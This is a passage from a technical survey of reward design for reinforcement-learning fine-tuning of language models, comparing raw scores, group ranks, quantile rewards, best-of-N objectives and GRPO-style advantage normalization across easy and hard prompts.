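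The choice matters most when one response is clearly better. Raising a response's lead from 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points to its predicted chance of being chosen, while raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 3, but training on raw scores rewards both improvements equally. If people always prefer one response to another, the formula requires an infinite gap between their scores, so the optimal policy under raw scores never produces the worse response, whatever β is. Quantiles lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty always has some effect, and the optimal policy can favor one response over another by a factor of at most e^(1/β) relative to the reference policy.

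Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation of a policy that comparison data can support without further assumptions. They require a measure to rise with the probability that people prefer the policy's response, and to weight each response by how often the policy produces it. Only win rates meet both conditions, but the paper's definition of win rate allows any strictly increasing function of the preference probability. If the Bradley-Terry formula holds, the average raw reward also counts as a win rate. Their argument therefore supports training on comparisons but doesn't favor ranks over scores.

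Ranks also differ from human preferences because they count a full win whenever one score exceeds another, even if the reward model predicts that people would be almost evenly split. In the earlier group with scores of 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0, the second-best response beats three of the other four, a win rate of 75%. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people would prefer it to those four only 47% of the time on average, because they would strongly prefer the best response and be almost evenly split on two of the others. Training on ranks makes this response more likely, while training on the predicted preferences would make it slightly less likely.

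A trainer could average those predicted probabilities instead of counting wins. The reward would still be bounded, and a near tie would count as about half a win. But this relies on the gaps between scores being accurate, which Choi and colleagues doubt.

### When the best policy stays the same

Raw and ranked rewards lead to the same policy if each response has a fixed score, there is no KL penalty, the policy can set its probabilities independently for each prompt, and training continues for long enough. The best policy then always produces the top-scoring response, and ranking does not change which response that is. Zhang and Ranganath prove a similar result for human preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry formula. Without a KL penalty, every strictly increasing function of the preference probability has the same optimal policy, which has the highest possible win rate against every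 opponent.

For group ranks, this is less obvious because the opponent changes during training. Yu shows that the expected update is zero only when all the responses a policy produces have the same score. If that score is below the maximum, the policy is unstable, because once a better response has even a small probability, training makes it more likely. If the score is the maximum, training makes any worse response that appears less likely.

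Training can still take a different path under ranking than under raw rewards. Yu gives an example with six responses that score 3, 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0. The policy produces the two best responses about 6% of the time in total and the middle one, which scores 1, about 68% of the time. Under ranking, the combined probability of the two best responses falls at first. The middle response beats the three worst ones, and because the policy produces it so often, its probability grows fastest. With centered raw rewards, the combined probability of the two best responses rises from the start, because their lead of 2 over the middle response counts for twice as much as its lead of 1 over the worst. The fall under ranking eventually reverses, but a run that stops early would end with a different policy. In a random search over 200,000 combinations of rewards and policies, Yu found such a fall in 3.2% of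 cases.

Most training runs stop well before the optimum, so how training proceeds may matter more than where the optimum lies. In Zhang and Ranganath's experiments, how well the optimization succeeded predicted a policy's performance better than which objective it used.

The KL penalty changes the destination itself. Suppose the reference policy has two equally likely responses to each of two prompts. They score 3 and 0 on one prompt, and 0.1 and 0 on the other. These are the optimal policies with β = 0.5:

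| Scores of the two responses | Share of better response, raw scores | Share of better response, quantiles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 99.8% | 73% |
| 0.1 and 0 | 55% | 73% |

The quantiles are 0.75 and 0.25 on both prompts. Changing β changes both entries in the last column equally, so no value of β reproduces the raw-score policy. As with group ranks, which result is better depends on whether the lead of 0.1 is reliable.

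Shared parameters have a similar effect even without a penalty. Training on one prompt also changes the model's answers to others, so a habit such as writing longer answers affects many prompts at once. If longer answers score 3 points higher on one prompt and 0.1 points lower on each of two others, the total change in raw score is +2.8, and training on centered rewards encourages the habit. With ranked rewards, the habit has one win and two losses, so training discourages it. Standardizing would discourage it too, because it removes differences in the size of the gap when each group contains only two different scores.

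### A gamble that usually wins

Random outcomes can make a high win rate and a high average reward incompatible. Suppose an agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that pays +1 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The gamble's average payoff is

$$0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times (-10) = -3.4$$

A policy trained for average reward should avoid the gamble, but the gamble beats the safe action in 60% of comparisons. If the current policy gambles with probability *s*, a gamble's expected win rate against that policy is 0.5 + 0.1(1 − *s*), and the safe action's is 0.5 − 0.1*s*. The gamble has the higher win rate for every value of *s*, so group ranks lead to a policy that always gambles. The result would be the same if the possible loss were 10,000.

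This error is not unique to ranking. Yu ran a small simulation of a similar gamble, which pays +1 with probability 0.9 and −20 otherwise. With GRPO's standardized advantages, the policy learned to gamble in all 20 runs, even though the gamble's average payoff is negative. It learned the safe action only when the advantages were not divided by the standard deviation.

Whether standardizing favors the 60% gamble or the safe action depends on the group's size and how many of its responses are gambles. In a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 however far apart the rewards are, so standardizing favors the gamble, as ranking does. In a group of eight with a single gamble, that gamble's advantage is 2.65 if it wins and −2.65 if it loses, so it still benefits on average. But when four of the eight responses are gambles, one loss of 10 pulls the group's mean below zero and gives the safe responses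 positive advantages. Averaged over the possible outcomes, standardizing then favors the safe action, which ranking never does.

This randomness matters for language models even though a reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time. It arises when an agent's actions have unpredictable results, and also when the model doesn't know whether it is right. Suppose a model can guess an answer or say that it doesn't know. A correct guess earns 1, a wrong guess earns -10, and saying it doesn't know earns 0. Guessing raises the average reward only if the model is right more than 10/11 of the time, or about 91%. If the guesses on any given prompt are either all right or all wrong, each group contains at most two different rewards. Ranking and standardizing then both encourage guessing once the model is right on more than half of such prompts, and only centering preserves the 91%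 threshold.

Yu warns that comparisons alone give too little weight to rare, large losses. This objection is serious when the reward was designed to measure severity, for example as money lost or as a fixed penalty for a dangerous action. In that case the trainer knows what a reward of −10 means, and ranking discards that information.

The objection is weaker when the score comes from a model trained on comparisons. A gap between two of its scores reflects how consistently people would choose one response over the other, not how much harm the worse one would do. Nearly everyone might reject a summary full of spelling mistakes, while many readers would miss a wrong medicine dose in another summary. The misspelled summary would then get the lower score, although the wrong dose is far more dangerous.

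The scores are also least well determined when the gaps between them are large. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that unanimous choices push the fitted gap toward infinity, and that in practice regularization keeps it finite. The size of a very large gap therefore depends partly on the reward model's training. Still, people may agree more readily about serious errors than about trivial ones, and where they do, ranking discards a rough but useful signal of severity. A trainer who cares about rare disasters probably needs a separate penalty for them, with or without ranking. A trainer who ranks rewards has to add the penalty after ranking to preserve its size.

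### A moving comparison and a fixed one

The number of stored reference responses limits how precisely a trainer can estimate a quantile. Balashankar and colleagues draw 100 reference responses per prompt. They show that with K samples, the largest error in any response's estimated quantile is, with probability 1 − δ, no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2K}}$$

For 100 samples and 95% confidence, the error bound is 0.136. At β = 0.1, an error of that size would change a response's optimal probability by a factor of nearly four, before normalization. Halving the bound requires four times as many samples.

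As the policy improves, more reference responses are needed, because more of the policy's responses beat all of them and get the same estimated quantile of 1. If a policy has reached the optimum for a given small β, the share of its responses that beat all K reference responses is roughly 1/(1 + Kβ) when K is large. With 100 reference responses, this is 9% for β = 0.1 and 50% for β = 0.01. Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20. When their training responses came from a stronger model, using more reference responses made little difference, because the training responses scored in the upper tail of the reference distribution, where there are few reference responses.

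A trainer can raise the ceiling by making the improved policy the new reference and sampling from it again. Matrenok and colleagues show that N rounds of this with penalty weight β have the same optimum as one round with β/N if the rewards stay fixed. Quantile rewards change, however, if the trainer recalculates them relative to the new policy. After one round at β = 0.1, a response that was at quantile 0.9 falls to 0.37. A second round would favor the top response over this one by a further factor of 2.7 with the old quantiles, but by more than 500 with the new ones.

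Recalculating the quantiles at every step gives the same expected reward as group ranks. If the KL penalty still refers to the original policy, group ranks therefore have a different optimum from fixed quantiles. Suppose that ranks run from 0 to 1 and the policy can set every probability freely. Training comes to rest when F(y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) is the same for all responses. If *q* is a response's exact quantile under the original reference policy, solving this condition gives

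$$\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{\beta a}{1-a\,q(x,y)}, \qquad a = 1-e^{-1/\beta}$$

The table shows how many times as likely each response becomes when β = 0.1:

| Original quantile | Fixed comparison | Moving comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0005 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.99 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 2,200 |

Both policies have a win rate of 90% over the reference policy. The fixed comparison reaches it with a KL divergence of 1.3, against 2.7 for the moving one, because it maximizes that win rate directly. The moving comparison leaves more probability on poor responses and puts far more on the very top of the range. The extra probability at the top is an advantage only if the reward model still correctly identifies the best of the highest-scoring responses.

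## Choosing how much the top ranks count

The ranks from 2 to −2 are evenly spaced, and using a reference quantile directly as the reward spaces percentiles evenly too. Ranking discards the reward model's own spacing, so the trainer has to choose one, and could instead use an increasing function of the quantile *q* as the reward. The function determines how much a response gains by moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th compared with moving from the 10th to the 19th.

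The table compares four functions at the start of training, when the policy is still the reference policy and its quantiles are uniform. Each entry is the reward minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation.

| Quantile of the response | q | log q | e^(10q) | −e^(−10q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.70 | −3.61 | −0.50 | −4.02 |
| 0.1 | −1.39 | −1.30 | −0.50 | −1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.31 | −0.47 | 0.47 |
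| 0.9 | 1.39 | 0.89 | 1.34 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 0.99 | 4.02 | 0.50 |

With equal spacing, the policy learns as much from telling bad responses apart as from telling good ones apart, and it maximizes the ordinary win rate. With e^(10q), only the top 23% of responses get a positive advantage, and a median response gets almost the same advantage as the worst one. The last column reverses this pattern, so the policy learns to avoid its worst responses but learns little from differences between the rest. The logarithm also puts most of its signal on the lowest-ranked responses, which is surprising because its optimal policy imitates picking the best of several responses.

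### The best of N responses

In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest. The winner has a quantile of at most *q* only if all N responses do. The draws are independent and the quantiles are uniform, so this has probability q^N. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's quantile:

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,q^N = N q^{N-1}$$

Ordinary sampling has a density of 1 everywhere, so N q^(N−1) is also the factor by which best-of-N sampling changes a response's probability. These are the factors for N = 4:

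| Quantile | Calculation | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 × 0.5³ | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 4 × 0.9³ | 2.92 |
| 0.99 | 4 × 0.99³ | 3.88 |

When the best of four responses is selected, a median response is selected only if the other three are all worse, which happens one time in eight. It has four chances to be drawn, so its probability is multiplied by 4 × 1/8 = 1/2. This factor is above 1 for responses above the 63rd percentile and is at most 4.

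Sampling four responses for every answer costs four times as much as sampling one. Best-of-N distillation trains the policy to produce the same distribution in a single draw. Balashankar and colleagues point out that its objective is the standard one with log q as the reward. The general formula for the optimal policy shows why:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\log q/\beta} \;=\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,q^{1/\beta}$$

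If the penalty weight β satisfies 1/β = N − 1, the resulting distribution is exactly the best-of-N distribution. For example, β = 1/3 gives the best of four. The first updates mostly remove bad responses, and later updates concentrate probability on the top ones.

### Training a policy that will be sampled several times

Distillation is designed for a developer who will draw one response after training. A developer who plans to keep drawing several needs a different reward. For this case, Balashankar and colleagues define an inference-time win rate. The trained policy and the reference policy each produce N responses, and the policy whose best response scores higher wins. They also consider comparing the worst responses instead, which represents an attacker who samples repeatedly until the model produces something harmful.

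Suppose N = 4 and training has just begun. A response from the trained policy decides the contest only if it beats its three companions and all four opposing responses, and the best of those seven is an opposing one. (If the best of the seven were a companion, the trained policy would have won anyway.) For a response at quantile q, the probability of this is (4/7)q⁷, so a response's value grows with the seventh power of its quantile. Raising the quantile from 0.9 to 1 adds 26 times as much value as raising it from 0.5 to 0.6. When the worst response counts, the same reasoning gives a penalty proportional to (1 − q)⁷.

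As the policy improves, a response's companions become harder to beat, and the ideal reward changes. If F(v) is the share of the trained policy's responses with quantiles of at most *v*, the ideal reward for best-of-N use is

$$\Phi(q) = -N^2\int_q^1 F(v)^{N-1}\,v^{N-1}\,dv$$

The reward depends on the policy through F, and the policy depends on the reward, so Balashankar and colleagues update each in turn until both stop changing. They can do this without training a language model. If scores never tie, the win rate and KL divergence of the optimal policy depend only on the function, β and N, not on the reward model or the reference policy.

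These calculations also make it possible to compare simpler functions at equal KL divergence. Both q and log q are optimal or nearly so for the ordinary win rate, but they do less well when each side draws four responses. There, e^(10q) does almost as well as the ideal reward for the best of four, and −e^(−10q) does almost as well for the worst of four. In the worst-of-N case, log q does better than the equally spaced q, as its heavy penalty on the lowest quantiles would suggest.

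They then trained a version of Google's PaLM-2 S with PPO, using a reward model built on PaLM-2 S as well. A larger model, PaLM-2 M, judged the results. The comparison methods were PPO on raw scores, IPO and two forms of best-of-N distillation. With N = 4, the gains over the best of these were:

| Task | What counts | Reward | Gain in win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Best of 4 | e^(10q) | Up to 3% |
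| Summaries of Reddit posts | Best of 4 | e^(10q) | Up to 8% |
| Harmless dialogue | Worst of 4 | −e^(−10q) | Up to 5% |

The judge agreed with human choices about 77% of the time, so a gain of 3% is small compared with its error rate. The gains also combine the effect of the exponential with the effect of using quantiles. With plain quantiles, the method already beat the other methods on ordinary win rate in both dialogue tasks but only matched them on summarization. The 8% gain on summaries is therefore the best evidence that the exponential itself helps.

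The function doesn't have to match N exactly. On helpful dialogue, e^(5q) did better for the best of two and e^(10q) did better for the best of four, but both beat the other methods at N = 2, 4 and 32. However, steep functions magnify errors in the estimated quantile. With 100 reference responses, the standard error at a quantile of 0.95 is about 0.02, and an error of that size changes e^(10q) by roughly a quarter.

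Balashankar and colleagues apply the KL penalty to single responses, even though the comparison is between the best or worst of several. They do this to keep the model useful for tasks where it generates only one response. Penalizing the difference between the two best-of-N distributions instead would reduce the problem to ordinary win-rate training.

### An exact policy for the best of k

Training often makes a model more accurate on a single try while reducing the range of problems it can solve in many tries. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, call this sharpening, and study objectives that score a policy by the best of *k* responses. For continuous scores, the objective is max@k, the expected highest reward among the *k*. They find an exact solution for the case where the reward is the reference quantile. The objective then compares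 the best of *k* responses from the policy with a single reference response, whereas Balashankar and colleagues draw the same number of responses from the policy and the reference.

Let G(q) be the share of the optimal policy's responses with quantiles of at most *q*. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(C+\frac{G(q)^k}{\beta}\right)$$

The bracket is the factor by which training changes a response's probability, so it is also the slope of G. This gives a differential equation, G′ = C + G^k/β, with G(0) = 0 and G(1) = 1. The second condition fixes the constant C:

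$$\int_0^1\frac{du}{C+u^k/\beta}=1$$

C and G depend only on *k* and β, so a trainer can compute them once for all prompts. The logarithm of the bracket, multiplied by β, then serves as an ordinary reward for one response at a time, so the policy doesn't need to generate *k* responses per prompt during training.

Solving the equation for k = 4 and β = 0.1 gives a policy with a KL divergence of 0.40 from the reference policy. The table compares it with a policy trained on plain quantiles (k = 1), with β set to 0.28 so that the KL divergence is the same.

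| Quantile | k = 4, β = 0.1 | k = 1, β = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.99 | 7.4 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 3.6 |

The policy for k = 4 favors the very best responses almost three times as strongly as the k = 1 policy does, but it also keeps far more of the worst ones. A bad draw matters little when three others can make up for it, so training uses the policy's limited movement away from the reference mainly to make the top responses more likely. On average, a single response from the k = 4 policy beats 70% of reference responses, and the best of four beats 95%. For the k = 1 policy, the figures are 75% and 93%.

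A reward that counts only the top ranks can thus leave a policy whose responses vary more in score than they would under equal spacing. Their ideas may not vary more, however, since the policy could keep many poor responses that all fail in the same way, and the quantiles would not show this.

Matrenok, Menet and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on programming problems, with rewards based on the share of test cases a program passed. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a set of competition tasks, k = 1 usually gave the largest improvement on a single try. Its lead over the original model shrank as the number of tries grew, and eventually disappeared. Training with k = 2 or k = 4 improved single-try results slightly less but did better with more tries. This held for both GRPO and a method that samples one new response per prompt.

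Pass rates often tie, so the formula was only approximate in these experiments. The result is also about how often at least one of several programs does well, which is indirect evidence of variety.

### Weights from ranks within the group

Rewards based on group ranks can also emphasize the top responses. If the best of eight responses gets a reward of 1 and the other seven get 0, a response's expected reward is the probability that it beats seven others, or q⁷, where q is the probability that it beats one. At the start of training, the expected update has the same direction as under the ideal reward for the best of four, where a decisive response also has to beat seven others. The updates are noisier, though, because only one response in each group gets a nonzero reward.

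Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026), in *Compute Aligned Training*, use group ranks as weights and keep the original rewards. For a policy that will be used with best-of-N sampling, they multiply each reward by

$$N\,\big(P_{<y}\big)^{N-1}$$

where P_{<y} is the probability that the policy produces a response scoring strictly lower than *y*. They estimate it as the share of the group that scores strictly lower. With eight responses and N = 4, the weights from best to worst are 2.68, 1.69, 0.98, 0.50, 0.21, 0.06, 0.01 and 0. This is the best-of-N density again, with the rank in place of the exact quantile. Because the weight multiplies the reward and doesn't replace it, the spacing of the raw scores still matters.

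Ousherovitch and Tewari derive the weight by leaving out most of the effect that making one response more likely has on how often the others are selected. With GRPO, they apply the weights to the standardized advantages, which can reverse the order of responses. In the earlier group with scores of 3.0, 0.1, 0.0, −0.1 and −1.0, standardizing gives the worst response the most negative advantage. For N = 4, the weighted advantages are 3.50, −0.17, −0.07, −0.01 and 0, so training discourages the second-best response most and doesn't discourage the worst one. The exact solution for max@k never reverses the order, because its reward always rises with the score.

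Ousherovitch and Tewari tested the best-of-N weights on ProtGPT2, a model that generates protein sequences rather than text. In one task, the reward had a low peak that was easy to reach and a higher one beyond a region of heavy penalties. Ordinary training settled on the low peak, with an average reward of 3.2. The weighted versions reached the higher peak and averaged between 8.0 and 9.8, so they did better on average even with a single sample.

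In the other task, the model had to produce a protein that complemented a given one. Ordinary training produced a narrow cluster of safe sequences, while the weighted versions produced a wider range. The weighted versions had a lower average reward on a single sample (5.4 to 5.8, against 7.3 for ordinary training) but a higher one on the best of 32 (9.9 to 10.0, against 8.9). The programming experiments showed the same tradeoff, but it was much smaller. The first task shows that wider sampling can also help a policy find a better kind of answer, in which case there may be no tradeoff.

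### When the choice stops mattering

In their paper on QRPO, Matrenok and colleagues show that all strictly increasing functions of the quantile with a finite value at the top quantile lead to the same optimal policy once β is small enough.

With a small β, the optimal policy produces almost only responses from the very top of the ranking. A smooth function is nearly a straight line over such a short range, so only its slope there matters, and doubling the slope has the same effect as halving β. The functions q and log q both have a slope of 1 at the top. With β = 0.1, q multiplies the probability of a response at quantile 0.9 by 3.7, and log q multiplies it by 3.8. At quantile 0.99, the factors are 9.0 and 9.9. This is why QRPO with plain quantiles comes close to best-of-N sampling.

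How small β must be depends on the function. The slope of −e^(−10q) at q = 1 is 0.00045, so β has to be well below that. At β = 0.01, plain quantiles make only the top 5% of responses more likely, while −e^(−10q) raises the probability of about half of all responses, none by more than a factor of 2.1.

Normal quantiles, the uneven spacing that Chen and colleagues use, don't meet the condition that the value be finite at the top. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under this spacing would typically produce responses ten standard deviations above the reference average on the normal scale. The reference policy would produce a response that good about once in 10²³ samples. No real run reaches that level, partly because the highest value in a group of eight is only 1.53.

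The result concerns only the optimum. Matrenok and colleagues report that log q did slightly worse than plain quantiles in preliminary experiments, although the two have nearly the same optimum at small β. They attribute such differences to the path training takes. A plausible cause is that the logarithm gives heavy weight to the worst responses, and a policy that already avoids terrible answers has little more to learn from them.

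For a short run, the advantages at the start of training are a better guide to what the model learns from a function than the function's optimal policy. The choice of function matters most when β is moderate or when the developer plans to sample several responses. If users will see a single response and β is small, there is little reason to expect much benefit from replacing equal spacing.

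## How training effort is divided between easy and hard prompts

The spacing of ranks determines how much each position counts within a single prompt. But a training run uses thousands of prompts to update the same parameters, so a large update for one prompt can override small updates for others. The rule that turns scores into advantages therefore also affects whether the policy learns mostly from prompts it usually fails, prompts it usually solves, or those in between.

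### What each rule raises when answers are right or wrong

Suppose a program gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and the policy answers a prompt correctly with probability p. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that the common advantage rules each raise an increasing function of p and differ only in which function that is.

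In a large group, centering gives a right answer an advantage of 1 − p and a wrong answer −p. If R is the reward, the average update is the gradient of p itself:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(R-p)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\, p$$

Centering therefore raises the average success rate, and a gain of one percentage point counts the same on every prompt. Standardizing also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is √(p(1 − p)):

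$$\frac{\nabla_\theta\, p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla_\theta\,\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\big)$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) reaches the same result for GRPO. Statisticians have long used this function to make the noise in a sample's observed share of successes about equal at every p. Without it, the noise is greatest when p is near one half.

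*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends a third rule, MaxRL, which centers the rewards and divides them by the group's mean reward. In a large group the mean is close to p, so the update approaches ∇p/p, the gradient of log p.

The rule weights each prompt by the factor that multiplies ∇p. Standardizing gives a weight of 2 at p = 0.5, 3.3 at p = 0.1 and 10 at p = 0.01, so a one-point gain on a prompt the policy solves once in a hundred tries counts five times as much as a one-point gain on a prompt it solves half the time. The weight is symmetric around p = 0.5, so it is also 10 at p = 0.99. Dividing by the mean gives weights of 2, 10 and 100 at the same three success rates, but only about 1 at p = 0.99.

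These weights matter when a parameter change helps on one prompt and hurts on another. Suppose a change would raise the success rate on a hard prompt from 1% to 3% but lower it on a medium one from 50% to 46%. Centering discourages the change because the average success rate falls. Standardizing encourages it because 2 arcsin √p rises by 0.15 on the hard prompt and falls by 0.08 on the medium one.

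Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. All of them are highest when p = 1, so a policy flexible enough to solve every prompt reaches the same optimum under any of the rules. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one depends on the task.

A high weight does not necessarily mean a large update, because ∇p is usually small when p is close to 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the update for a single group. If K of G answers are right, the GRPO update is

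$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_{\text{right}}-\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{K(G-K)}}{G}$$

where each s̄ is the average of ∇ log π over the right or wrong answers. With centering alone, the multiplier is σ² instead of σ. Both are largest for an evenly split group, so standardizing only narrows the lead of medium prompts. In a group of eight, the multiplier for four right answers is 1.5 times the multiplier for one right answer under standardizing, and 2.3 times under centering.

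Bay and Yearick applied this to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems that includes an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's success rate on each one. They treated each problem as having its own parameter, the log odds of a right answer. With large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total update under centering and 24.7% under standardizing. The share of the update from problems with success rates between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% under centering to 17.5% under standardizing.

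### Small groups flatten the weights

The weight of 10 at p = 0.01 applies only to very large groups. Using the exact formulas in these papers, the weights for realistic group sizes are:

| Success rate | Standardizing, very large group | Standardizing, group of 64 | Standardizing, group of 8 | Dividing by the mean, group of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1.86 | 1.98 |
| 0.1 | 3.33 | 3.25 | 2.33 | 5.22 |
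| 0.01 | 10.05 | 6.74 | 2.61 | 6.79 |

Under centering, the weight is (G − 1)/G at every success rate.

Standardizing cannot give a prompt a weight above √(G − 1), the largest advantage possible in a group of G. A single right answer among eight gets this maximum of 2.65 whether the policy's true success rate is 10% or 1%, because the advantage is calculated only from the group's rewards, which are the same in both cases. When G is two or three, all groups with both right and wrong answers have the same standard deviation, so dividing by it scales their updates equally and leaves easy and hard prompts with equal weight.

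Bay and Yearick calculate that a prompt with a 5% success rate needs a group of 69 responses to reach 95% of its large-group update, while a prompt with a 50% success rate needs only 11. They also simulated training on 6,000 artificial prompts, with groups of eight responses and success rates that followed the distribution in Big-Math. The easiest and hardest prompts accounted for 17.0% of the total update under standardizing and 14.3% under centering, a much smaller difference than in the large-group figures.

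After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start had reached an average success rate of 0.99 with standardizing and 0.88 with centering. Part of this difference may come from step size, because a standardized update is at least twice as large as a centered one for the same group. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so training on hard prompts could not harm performance on the others, although it might in a language model.

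Groups that are all right or all wrong produce no update. The probability of getting one is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

If a model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the chance that a group of eight answers is all correct or all incorrect is 0.8% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 92% at p = 0.01. Across Big-Math, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect, as would 17% of groups of 64. The training method DAPO discards these groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of groups with both correct and incorrect answers.

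### What ranking does to the weights

When answers are marked right or wrong, midranks only rescale the centered rewards, so they give every prompt the same weight, as centering does. The average update is exactly 2∇p for any group size. Standardizing the ranks afterwards restores GRPO's uneven weights.

Breaking ties at random leaves the average update at 2∇p but adds noise, especially on very easy and very hard prompts. In groups of eight, the random order accounts for 33% of the mean squared advantage at p = 0.5, 76% at p = 0.1 and 97% at p = 0.01. With random tie-breaking on a very hard dataset, most of each batch would therefore go to updates that cancel out only over many steps.

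### Bias in small groups

A small group also gives an imprecise estimate of the success rate, which serves as the baseline. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) studies the error in groups that contain both right and wrong answers, since only these produce an update. Suppose the true success rate p is 0.05 and the group size G is 8. A mixed group has at least one right answer, so its success rate is at least 12.5%. The average baseline over mixed groups is 14.9%, about three times the true rate.

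On a prompt that the model answers correctly 5% of the time (p = 0.05), a right answer gets an average advantage of 0.83 instead of 1 − p = 0.95. On easy prompts, the estimated advantage is too high, so wrong answers get too small a penalty. Yang and colleagues conclude that the policy learns too little from hard prompts and exploits easy ones too much.

Centered rewards do not tilt the average update toward easy prompts. The advantage of 0.83 is seven eighths of 0.95, and Bay and Yearick prove that the same factor of (G − 1)/G applies to every prompt. The factor arises because each response is included in the average used as its baseline, and a slightly higher learning rate cancels it. Groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect contribute nothing, so the average update over all groups is still proportional to ∇p. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline is unbiased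 when averaged over all groups.

Resampling can shift training effort toward hard prompts. If a trainer keeps sampling new groups for the same prompt until one is mixed, the prompt's weight is divided by its chance of producing a mixed group. At p = 0.05 that chance is 34%, so the weight triples, while at p = 0.5 the weight hardly changes. If the trainer instead moves on to other prompts, the relative weights stay the same.

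Standardizing does have an error that depends on difficulty. At p = 0.01, the large-group formula gives a right answer an advantage of 9.95, but a group of eight can give at most 2.65. Yang and colleagues prove that when p is below 1/G, the average advantage of a right answer is always smaller than the large-group value. This is the same flattening as in the table, and it is a problem only if the large-group weights are desirable.

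Their remedy tracks the policy's recent accuracy and gives more weight to prompts that are hard relative to that accuracy. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. These results support giving hard prompts more weight, but they don't show that a statistical bias made the earlier weights wrong.

### Whether the weights matter in practice

Several direct comparisons found little difference between the rules. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using groups of eight responses. Standard GRPO, run with one random seed, reached 0.526 accuracy after 80 steps. Four variants changed how the method normalized advantages or response lengths, and their averages over two seeds ranged from 0.497 to 0.537. The variant that did not divide advantages by the standard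 deviation scored 0.529 and 0.544, both above GRPO, but its average lead was smaller than the difference between its two seeds.

Dividing by the standard deviation also made little difference in larger runs. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found similar performance when dividing by each prompt's standard deviation, dividing by the whole batch's, and not dividing at all. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, describes a similar comparison that found no significant effect on test performance or response length.

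*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports much larger differences for division by the mean. In one experiment, a small model learned to solve mazes from a set of a million. MaxRL with four responses per maze did better than centering with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128. In another experiment, language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on a single try and more often found at least one right answer in many tries.

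The length of training may explain part of the disagreement. Division by the mean, the rule MaxRL uses, didn't stand out among Hou's variants, but Hou's runs lasted only 80 steps of 32 questions each, which covered less than half of the 6,400 training questions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* trained a smaller model on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. MaxRL improved more slowly than the other two rules at first. They peaked after about ten passes, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30, so a run as short as Hou's would have ended before MaxRL moved ahead.

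Ranking with midranks but without standardizing should therefore behave like centering on such tasks. The choice probably makes little difference over a short training run, but flat weights could be a disadvantage in a long one with many hard prompts.

Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, found a far larger gap that the weights cannot explain. Their rule gives every right answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer −1, so groups that are all right or all wrong still produce an update. In a logged GSM8K run with groups of four, 69% of groups were all right or all wrong. The rule reached 73.8% accuracy over seven seeds, against 28.4% for a rule based on the group mean.

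The average update under their rule is 2∇p, the same as with midranks. In groups of four, even standardizing gives nearly flat weights, between 1.62 and 1.73. All these rules therefore have almost the same objective, so the gap in performance must come from how training proceeds, such as the noise in the updates or their size. The result shows that two rules with the same objective can perform very differently.

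### Graded rewards and equal updates

Reward models give graded scores, so the responses to a prompt rarely all get the same reward. If rewards are only centered, a prompt whose scores span 1 has advantages 100 times as large as a prompt whose scores span 0.01 in the same pattern. Ranking removes this difference, but so does standardizing, so the two prompts already had equally large advantages under GRPO before a trainer switches to ranking.

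Ranking evens out training effort across prompts only slightly more than standardizing does. Standardizing gives every prompt the same mean squared advantage, but the average absolute advantage still depends on how the scores are distributed. In a group of eight, it is 1 if the scores form two equal-sized clusters and 0.66 if seven scores are the same and one differs. With ranks from 2 to −2 and no ties, it is always 1.14.

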